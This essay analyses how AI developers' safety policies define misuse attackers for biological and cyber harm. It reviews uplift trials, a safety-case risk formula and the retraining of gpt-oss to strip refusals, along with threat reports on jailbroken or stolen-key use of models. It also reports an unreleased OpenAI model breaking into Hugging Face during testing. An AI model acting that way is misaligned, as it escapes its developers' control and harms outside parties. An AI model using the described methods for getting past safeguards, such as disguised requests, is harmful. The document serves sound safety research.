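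Anthropic's biological threshold no longer mentions states, but the company still expects them to attack its filters for biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its public reward scheme. One reason was to stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams working on bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes that tested those filters from April to September.

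### Meta's "net new" test

Meta says its threat scenarios consider both state and non-state actors and distinguish between high and low skill. But none of its chemical, biological or cyber scenarios identifies the attacker as a state, so the statement alone is of little use to a tester. The best guide to when a state would matter is the framework's rule on which catastrophes to include.

An outcome must meet four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace and simulate a path to it. It must be catastrophic, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the outcome, as described, can't come about today with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI. Meta says the description can include the scale of the harm, the actor and the cost.

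A government with a chemical weapons programme can already produce a well-known nerve agent, so its doing so is not a net new outcome. Three people with undergraduate chemistry probably can't, so their success would be. The government's production could also count if the outcome were described differently, for example as producing the agent for a hundredth of the cost with a model's help. A state developing a pathogen with properties that no laboratory has yet achieved would also be a net new outcome.

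Meta's test therefore excludes states only for outcomes they can already achieve without AI, which is narrower than excluding them because they have a comparable system. For example, a state's scientists might be unable to design a certain pathogen by themselves but able to do so with a model the state has trained. On the comparable-system argument, another company's release adds little for this state. Under Meta's test, the outcome is still net new, because the state's own model is general-purpose AI and doesn't count as an existing tool.

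Anthropic's baseline has a similar effect. It suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023 when deciding whether a team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. This comparison would leave out a strong model that a state built in 2026.

Fixing the baseline at 2023, or at no AI at all, helps keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If every developer instead compared its new model with its rivals' latest models, each could truthfully report a small increase while the total risk kept rising. A fixed baseline shows how dangerous a capability is, but developers need a separate comparison to estimate how much risk a particular release adds.

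Both companies' policies address that second question. Meta evaluates comparable models, including other developers', and publishes the results alongside its own. If Anthropic wants to justify going ahead partly because other models already pose similar risks, it must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and explain how much the comparison influenced the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

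These rules concern rival companies, and neither policy extends them to governments with their own models. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a state, but it would need evidence of what the state's models can do, which is much harder to get than a competitor's test results.

### Why cyber policies describe the attack

For cyber harm, OpenAI and Meta pay much less attention to who the attacker is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra reached it because, given suitable tools, it could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing the individual steps. The definition of Critical does not depend on who is using the model.

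Meta similarly describes three kinds of attack. The first is breaking into an organisation whose security is typical of its kind, for example to hold it to ransom. The second is automatically finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find. The third is fraud on a much larger scale, such as scams in which the criminal builds a relationship with the victim over weeks. Each counts only if the AI makes the attack significantly cheaper or faster.

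One explanation for the contrast is that biological attacks require physical work. Someone has to obtain materials, grow an organism and notice when a culture has gone wrong, so the value of a model's advice depends on who receives it. A cyberattack takes place on computers, where the model can do the work itself, and the user needs to know less as the model carries out more of the attack alone.

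In the extreme case, there is no human attacker. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A threshold based on a malicious user's skill would not cover this incident, but one based on the attack could. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, partly because of the breach, so the framework's division between novices and experts may change. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra in September.

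Another likely reason is that developers can test cyberattacks directly, by letting a model attack a practice network and seeing whether the attack works. Nobody can run an equivalent test with a pathogen, so biological evaluations rely more on asking how far a certain kind of person would get with a model's help.

Cyber and biological threats also differ in how many people can already carry out attacks. Many people can already break into computers for money, and a model might mainly let them do it more often and more cheaply. Very few people can make a biological weapon, so it matters more who else could make one with a model's help. Meta's headings reflect this difference. Its cyber outcomes are about cost, automation and scale, while two of its three chemical and biological outcomes are about proliferation to new groups.

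The contrast is only a tendency, since Microsoft and Amazon grade cyber attackers by skill, much as they do for biology. The most precisely described attacker in Zhang's survey is also a hacker. In 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million for computing. Magic was concerned that this person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Pairing a student's skill with a large budget is informative because money for running a model may make up for missing skill.

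A scenario that describes only the attack can leave out a change in who is able to carry it out. Meta's scenarios compare an attack's cost and time with what is feasible "within the ecosystem" without frontier AI. If a model let a beginner carry out a ransomware attack for exactly what it costs a professional gang, the attack would be no cheaper than before. Read literally, the scenario wouldn't cover it, even though many more people could now launch the attack. Meta's broader heading, which also refers to lowering the barrier to an attack, would cover this case, but a tester who worked from the scenario alone could miss it.

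Meta considers the attacker later, if a model crosses its cyber threshold. The company promises to study how much the capability would then help attackers and defenders, given the motivation, funding and skill of each. It may then give defenders, such as large software providers, access on different terms. A company can put off defining the attacker in its policy, but it still has to do so when deciding who gets access.

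### Developers that name no actor

Four of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) describe no attacker for either kind of harm. The other eight describe an attacker for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, but they say much less about radiological and nuclear attackers than about chemical and biological ones.

Fewer policies name an actor for cyber harm. Anthropic has no entry, and Meta's is doubtful because the passage Zhang quotes, about expert teams needing a month to find a flaw, describes the difficulty of the task rather than the attacker. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, refers to "a determined actor" and lists techniques such as fine-tuning and tool use. Its entry for biological harm is more helpful because it specifies a person with only introductory experience of biology.

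A policy that names no attacker can be stricter than one that does. A company that promised to act if its model could help anyone build a weapon would be promising more than a company that mentioned only novices. But testers must still choose whom to recruit and how much effort to allow, and an outsider can't tell from the policy whether they chose well.

Companies that use undefined labels have the same problem. Microsoft, for example, sensibly states that its estimates of what testers could draw out of a model should reflect the resources that actors have. But nobody can check whether Microsoft has done this for a "well-resourced" actor without knowing what resources it had in mind.

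Some leading open-weight developers are missing from the survey. Zhang found that companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing about the attackers they consider. Publishing nothing is more serious for an open-weight developer, because it can't monitor people who have downloaded its model or take the model back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can update its filters or close an account if it has misjudged its attackers.

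Developers that don't name threat actors can no longer justify the omission by saying their models are too weak. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, and the top models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts.

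Companies that don't describe attackers publicly may still test for them privately. Developers can describe attackers even when they release model weights openly. Meta, for example, commits to considering a different adversary for each form of release. For a closed model, it assumes someone who has ordinary access and uses the best available jailbreaks. For open weights, it adds someone who can change the model's behaviour through further training. These descriptions cover the attacker's access and skill with AI but don't mention biology or hacking, and any open-weight developer could adopt them.

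### What governments ask for

Official guidance asks developers to consider an attacker but mostly lets them choose which one. NIST gives the clearest official encouragement to consider states, suggesting that a nation state may need its own threat model, but its guidelines are voluntary. The European Union's rule on matching elicitation to potential misuse actors requires developers to choose an actor, but they could comply by choosing a weak one.

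On chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and rarely prescribed particular technical measures. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks, and the EU's AI Act imposes similar documentation and transparency duties.

SB 53 has its own definition of catastrophic risk, with specific thresholds, and Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Its March 2026 compliance framework describes attackers in the same terms as its voluntary policy at the time: people with basic technical backgrounds, and moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic wrote both descriptions itself. Another developer could disclose that it tests only for novices, or that it also tests for state programmes, and either disclosure would inform the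 public about its practices.

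## How does the choice of actor change the test and its result?

Most safety policies that name an attacker begin with a novice. Novices are the easiest attackers to imitate because students can stand in for them. Two trials that appeared in February 2026 gave novices access to leading AI models from mid-2025. The models helped a great deal in one trial and very little in the other.

### Novices at a computer

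Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested biology tasks that people can do on a computer. (A different Zhang devised the six-attribute scheme for describing attackers.) The researchers, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI, Oxford and Berkeley, counted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices. Ten participants, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, using AI on alternate tasks. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of these did one long task each, with or without AI.

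The eight sets of tasks included troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens and programming simulated laboratory equipment. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question in most of the written sets, and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a virus design exercise. People in the AI group could ask several models the same question, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. The control group had web search without AI summaries.

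Access to the models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of about three and a half. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores, but they also had much more time, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

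The virus design exercise was an exception. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, no real difference. The organisers had given participants the published paper describing the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right source. The result is unreliable because the organisers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help. Even so, a trained biologist who knows the key papers starts roughly where these participants did, and may gain less from a model that is mainly good at finding them.

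Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On questions about molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49% by itself and the assisted novices scored 25%. Presumably the novices asked poor questions or didn't recognise good answers, so a user with better judgement could get much more out of the same models. A typical beginner might do even worse, because some of these novices had worked on evaluating AI models before.

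About 90% of participants in the AI group didn't mention any trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder realistic misuse. That seems too strong, because some participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, and many of the questions could pass for ordinary laboratory problems.

The ten people who answered most of the written questions are also a poor match for the attacker in many policies, who has a basic technical background that a film graduate usually lacks. Someone with two years of chemistry would probably start above 5%, and it's hard to guess from this trial whether they would gain more or less.

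### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teacher.

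A random half of the participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't settle much about the whole process. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The partial results are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the control group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible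 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' transcripts help explain the small effect. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They often gave wrong answers for a task that required choosing DNA fragments and reagents, and the AI group asked for the correct materials no more often than the control group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models whose researcher helped run the trial, notes that o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a score is evidently a poor predictor of what a beginner can do in the lab.

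The models in the two trials were of similar age, so progress in AI can't explain the different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, so a developer who tests novices only on written questions may overestimate what the novices could make.

Neither trial is strong evidence about the models of late 2026. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A company that cited the small effect in the laboratory trial as evidence that a new model poses little risk in novices' hands would be relying on results from systems that its model had long surpassed.

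### How long a novice keeps trying

An attacker decides when to give up, unlike participants in a trial, who stop when the organisers tell them to. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the attacker's decision in an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical assistant that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

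Their novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer asks experts to estimate a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The experts also estimate a distribution, f(t), of how much time novices are willing to spend. If novices make a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected yearly damage is

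R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the protected assistant, then subtracts the first figure from the second. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift, but it is closer to marginal risk because it also depends on the number of attempts and the damage. The printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the definitions include a separate curve for having no assistant.

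Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Members of a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend getting past the protections. If a novice makes Q requests a day with an unprotected assistant, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes extra time E(r), then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some novices will have given up by then.

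The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred novices make an attempt each year, and they spend as much time evading the safeguards as doing useful work. Someone willing to spend twelve months therefore gets six months of help.

| Novice gives up after | Number of novices | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
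| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | 100 in total | 0.13 | 1.90 | 0.86 |

The assistant adds 1.77 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.73 with them, so the safeguards remove a bit more than half of the added risk. The ten most patient novices account for 0.4 of the remaining 0.73, and a month-long test would miss them almost entirely.

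The form of the delay matters too. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes one month, after which it works on every request. Novices who give up after a month get no help, but those who keep going for a year have eleven months of unrestricted help, and their chance of success rises back towards 10%. Reporting only the average delay would hide this difference.

When a red team member's account would be banned, the organisers add time to that member's score instead of locking them out. A separate team works out how long an attacker would need to open a new account. After release, the red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In the paper's illustrative simulation, the risk takes about three months to exceed the acceptable level after a jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, because novices still have a lot of work to do.

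Most of this depends on the attacker being a novice. Clymer and colleagues require a red team whose members are more competent than the average novice and have at least as many resources. They assume that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that making more requests in a day wouldn't help much. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate.

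It would be hard to choose cautious values that also covered a funded team. Such a team could buy accounts in bulk, divide the work among many people and pay someone else for a jailbreak. It might also have finished every step except the one that needed the model, in which case a month would be far too long to leave a weakness unfixed. The paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that its method works badly when an attacker can cause great harm with only a few requests.

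### Teams that already have experts

Researchers have run fewer trials with experts, and the results include some warning signs. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to plan the creation of a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, any uplift was at most mild and not statistically significant. Still, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, while the difference for students was 0.25 points. The larger gain for experts might be chance, but it's the opposite of what one would expect if experts had nothing to learn from a model.

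Anthropic has since found a significant effect with a much stronger model. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) is whether a model could replace rare specialists. The company tests for this with exercises involving people and with automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, and then makes an overall judgement. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but described this as much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

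Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) relies heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests for chemical and biological risk, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts.

Judging a model by one serious weakness makes sense when the threshold is about replacing a person, since one such weakness can be enough to make someone a poor replacement. But how serious a weakness is depends on who else is on the team. If a model proposes good designs but misses a basic error in one of them, a novice is stuck, while a group of recent PhDs may catch the error in an afternoon. The best evidence would come from watching such a group use the model for weeks and seeing which of the model's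 failures the group could fix.

A model can also stay below the threshold and still be dangerous in the hands of a well-resourced team. For example, it might save the team six months of work without replacing a specialist the team lacks. Anthropic said this kind of danger applied to Mythos 5, which it thought could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards. A result below CB-2 therefore doesn't mean that a model gives experts little help, and a developer concerned about experts needs to report how much the model helps them as well as whether it crosses the threshold.

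Developers should also test safeguards differently when the attackers are capable. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A red team that sends only openly harmful requests will not find out whether a filter catches disguised ones. Red teamers need to know enough biology to split a project into innocent-looking requests and combine the answers, and few skilled jailbreakers have that training.

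The form of release also narrows the choice of actor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two ways. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An attacker who wants to misuse Mythos has to get through the application process or already work at an approved organisation. In biomedical research, such an attacker would probably be a trained scientist, so a trial with novices would be nearly irrelevant to Mythos, though it might be the right test for Fable.

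### Attackers who can pay for more attempts

In cybersecurity, money can partly substitute for skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found that AI agents succeed at more cyber tasks when testers give them larger token budgets. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget limits how many an agent can use. An agent with more tokens can explore more of a network, recover from mistakes and try again.

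A token budget is therefore an assumption about how much the attacker can spend, even if the testers chose it to limit their own spending. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Fable and Mythos 5.2. At that price, the $1,000 available to RAND's lowest tier of attacker would buy 25 million output tokens, and the $1 million available to a crime syndicate would buy 25 billion. Both would get somewhat fewer because they would also have to pay for the text the agent reads. A developer that stopped its agents at 10 million tokens could not rule out that either attacker would succeed.

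Testers can't always afford to spend as much as the attacker they have in mind, but they can run the same tasks at several budgets and publish the success rate at each. If the success rate levels off well below the attacker's budget, a larger test would probably add little. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound for attackers who can spend more.

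### An attacker who can retrain the model

The most explicit published account of a well-resourced attacker comes from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller open-weight model in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two extra questions that OpenAI investigated because the release was irreversible. The first was whether an adversary could train the larger model further until it reached the High level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

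In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outputs), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

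That last assumption is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost a little over $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. This attacker must therefore differ from a small AI company mostly in expertise, data and the ability to pay for failed experiments.

OpenAI played the attacker, using its own best training methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's general ability. It then trained the model further in each field. For biology, the model practised searching the web and trained on extra specialist data, some of which a novice probably couldn't have put together. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking competitions.

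Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that rarely refused, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model with jailbreaks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two models scored about the same on four tests from SecureBio. Across biology and cybersecurity together, the researchers found that gpt-oss remained below o3.

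The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was about as good as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On written questions about planning a biological attack, it was within the margin of error of all three. It was clearly ahead on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

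OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so it compared the worst case for its own model, gpt-oss, with a milder case for the others. The rivals' worst-case scores would probably have been higher, in which case gpt-oss added less risk than the comparison implies. This makes the comparison cautious, but testing all the models the same way would have given a better estimate of marginal risk.

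Using more computing when running the model did not improve its scores in biology. The researchers had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. This doesn't directly contradict the results on cyber tasks, because voting fails whenever most of the copies make the same mistake, whereas a hacker can run an agent many times and see which attempt got in. A would-be bioterrorist who receives ten different protocols has no easy way to find out which one works. Extra spending on computing is therefore likely to help an attacker most where results are easy to check.

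OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI released both sizes of gpt-oss.

### What METR's review found

METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In one of the urgent ones, METR asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the attacker's computing, expertise and data, and METR treats the description in the published paper as the response. However, outside reviewers could only suggest work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

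OpenAI reported adopting nine of the recommendations. METR counted eight, plus one that it said OpenAI had partly addressed, an urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which score would have stopped the release, though they can see how hard OpenAI tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

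METR notes in a footnote that a biology start-up might extensively retrain a model for its own purposes and then publish the improved version for others to use. The study left out this actor because OpenAI's threat model assumed an attacker with fewer resources.

The omission matters because High concerns novices, while the study assumes that an expert with millions of dollars retrains the model. In practice, one person may do the retraining and another may use the result. A novice doesn't need to know anything about reinforcement learning if somebody else has trained the model and posted it. The start-up may have no bad intentions, and it might have much better biological data than OpenAI collected for its test. A threat model for open weights should describe who could improve the model as well as who could then use it to cause harm.

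Zhang found that some of the leading open-weight developers publish almost nothing about the attackers they consider, so it is hard to tell how many later developers have repeated the exercise. An outsider can't distinguish a developer that retrained its model and found nothing alarming from one that never tried. OpenAI's result may not hold for newer models, because it covered only one model and its rivals as of August 2025, and both the released models and the methods for retraining them have improved since then.

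### When a result applies to another actor

A demonstration of danger usually applies to stronger attackers as well. If a beginner with $1,000 can get an agent to break into a well-defended network, a crime syndicate can presumably do the same. This is evidence of what the syndicate can achieve with the agent, but it is little evidence of uplift, because the syndicate may already have been able to break in without it.

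A reassuring result from a test on novices doesn't apply equally to more skilled attackers. Many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed because they lacked lab practice or didn't notice that a model had chosen the wrong materials. An experienced biologist has fewer of these problems. A developer that has tested only novices should report that it has very little evidence about trained biologists.

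It is more reasonable to argue from a strong attacker to a weaker one. If OpenAI's researchers could not bring a model up to a certain level with their best methods, a hobbyist with a rented computer is unlikely to do it. Several conditions have to hold before the developer can treat the result as an upper bound:

- The testers got at least as much out of the model as the weaker attacker could. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI scored 28% on one set of difficult questions, while the best model alone scored 21% after a single plain prompt.
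- The test covers the help that the weaker attacker needs. A beginner may benefit most from patient explanation, which a test for specialists would leave out.
- The weaker attacker cannot borrow a stronger one's work, such as a shared jailbreak or a retrained model that someone has posted online.
- Tools and methods have not improved much since the test.

Even then, the bound applies to the chance of success with the model, and uplift can still be larger for the weaker attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model raises a specialist team's chance of success from 60% to 65% and a novice's from 1% to 15%. The novice is still far less likely to succeed but has gained 14 percentage points, nearly three times the specialists' gain. A developer that measured only the specialists' gain could easily conclude that the model made little difference to anyone.

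OpenAI's study meets these conditions fairly well for a lone novice who downloads gpt-oss and has to retrain it without help. It gives much weaker assurance about a novice who finds a version that a well-funded biology company has already improved. It gives no assurance about a government with a frontier-scale training programme, which could retrain gpt-oss far more extensively than OpenAI did. However, such a government might have a better model of its own and no reason to retrain gpt-oss.

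## Who has been caught misusing released models?

Trials and safety cases use stand-ins for real attackers, but AI companies also have evidence about actual offenders. They employ investigators to look for harmful use of their models, ban the accounts involved, and publish some of the findings in threat intelligence reports. A developer can use these reports to check whether the threat actors it tests for resemble the people caught misusing models.

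Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The five cases in the table range from one person working alone to a group with apparent links to a government.

| Who | What they could already do | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Unclear | Helped develop a new way into websites, coordinated AI agents that looked for weaknesses, and helped build a search engine for stolen data |
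| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Large data thefts followed by extortion | Did nearly all the work in one theft, which took data from about 200 customers of a software company |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha | Had some training; one had been an intern at a security company | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, wrote attack code and gathered intelligence |
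| A Russian espionage group, which public reporting links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard | Espionage, probably with custom tools | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, and sorted stolen data |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Had the hardware and relevant expertise | Wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles in place of human programmers |

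The hacktivist, working alone for about a month, went after 42 organisations in and around European politics, got inside at least 14, and published a service that let users search by name for people linked to a political movement. One person working for that long falls near the second of RAND's five tiers, so a developer could easily underestimate this kind of attacker. The hacktivist used Claude through keys stolen from paying customers. A key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner, so the hacktivist's own budget didn't limit the computing. The ShinyHunters affiliates did the same for about three weeks with a key they had taken from a victim. A developer that bases its token budget on what an attacker could afford will sometimes set it too low.

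Formal qualifications can also be a misleading guide to skill. Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, whom a careless tester might recruit as novices. But one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the group targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

Anthropic concludes that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-sponsored hackers and smaller criminal groups, which seems too strong. The hacktivist and the Russian group each targeted more than twenty organisations, but that doesn't imply similar ability, because a political party's website is usually easier to break into than a defence ministry. Anthropic also found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step,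 so a developer that tested only autonomous agents would learn little about them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case dates from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to AI CERTs, a training and certification company, Anthropic found that its programming tool Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps.

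Some researchers urged caution because outsiders had done little to validate the account. Anthropic holds the records of what the group asked Claude to do, so nobody else can easily check the steps. Anthropic has also become more guarded in describing the group, and in September 2026 it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

Even if the 90% figure is right, it is a poor measure of uplift. It counts a routine scan and a decision about which stolen password to try next as equal steps. It also reflects how the group divided its work, not what the group could have done without Claude. A state-sponsored group could presumably have paid people to do many of the same steps, though perhaps more slowly and against fewer targets.

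Methods that Anthropic first documented in a suspected state campaign reached hacktivists in less than a year. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same methods in every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the system needed to run a team of AI agents through an attack. Even a developer that has decided to test only for weaker attackers therefore has good reason to study state cases closely.

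### What Google and OpenAI have seen

Google's reports describe a similarly rapid change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. In a passage of the report quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities. In May, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Google announced that it had caught criminals with an attack it believed they had developed with AI. The attack targeted a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

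By September, Google was reporting that espionage groups, criminals and influence operators were using AI agents in live operations. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services, as in Anthropic's cases.

Then in November Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system found flaws, wrote attacks and launched them without a person intervening. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code, but it named no group or state. The comments are decent evidence of the programmer's language, but not of whether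 the programmer worked for a government, a gang or nobody.

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8), concerns propaganda and shows how little a model may contribute to a successful operation. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, partly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

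OpenAI still put this operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far propaganda spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. In June, OpenAI had exposed two Chinese campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Both relied on ChatGPT much more heavily for their posts and images, but neither gained much genuine attention. Three operations are far too few to establish a pattern, but ranking these three by how often they used the model would have put the two Chinese campaigns above the one that spread furthest.

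### State-linked users of foreign models

The operators in the June report reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. One set of accounts probably belonged to staff at a private technology company that worked for Chinese provincial governments. OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American model when China has strong models of its own. It found the choice odd partly because the Chinese strategy it had described in February emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines.

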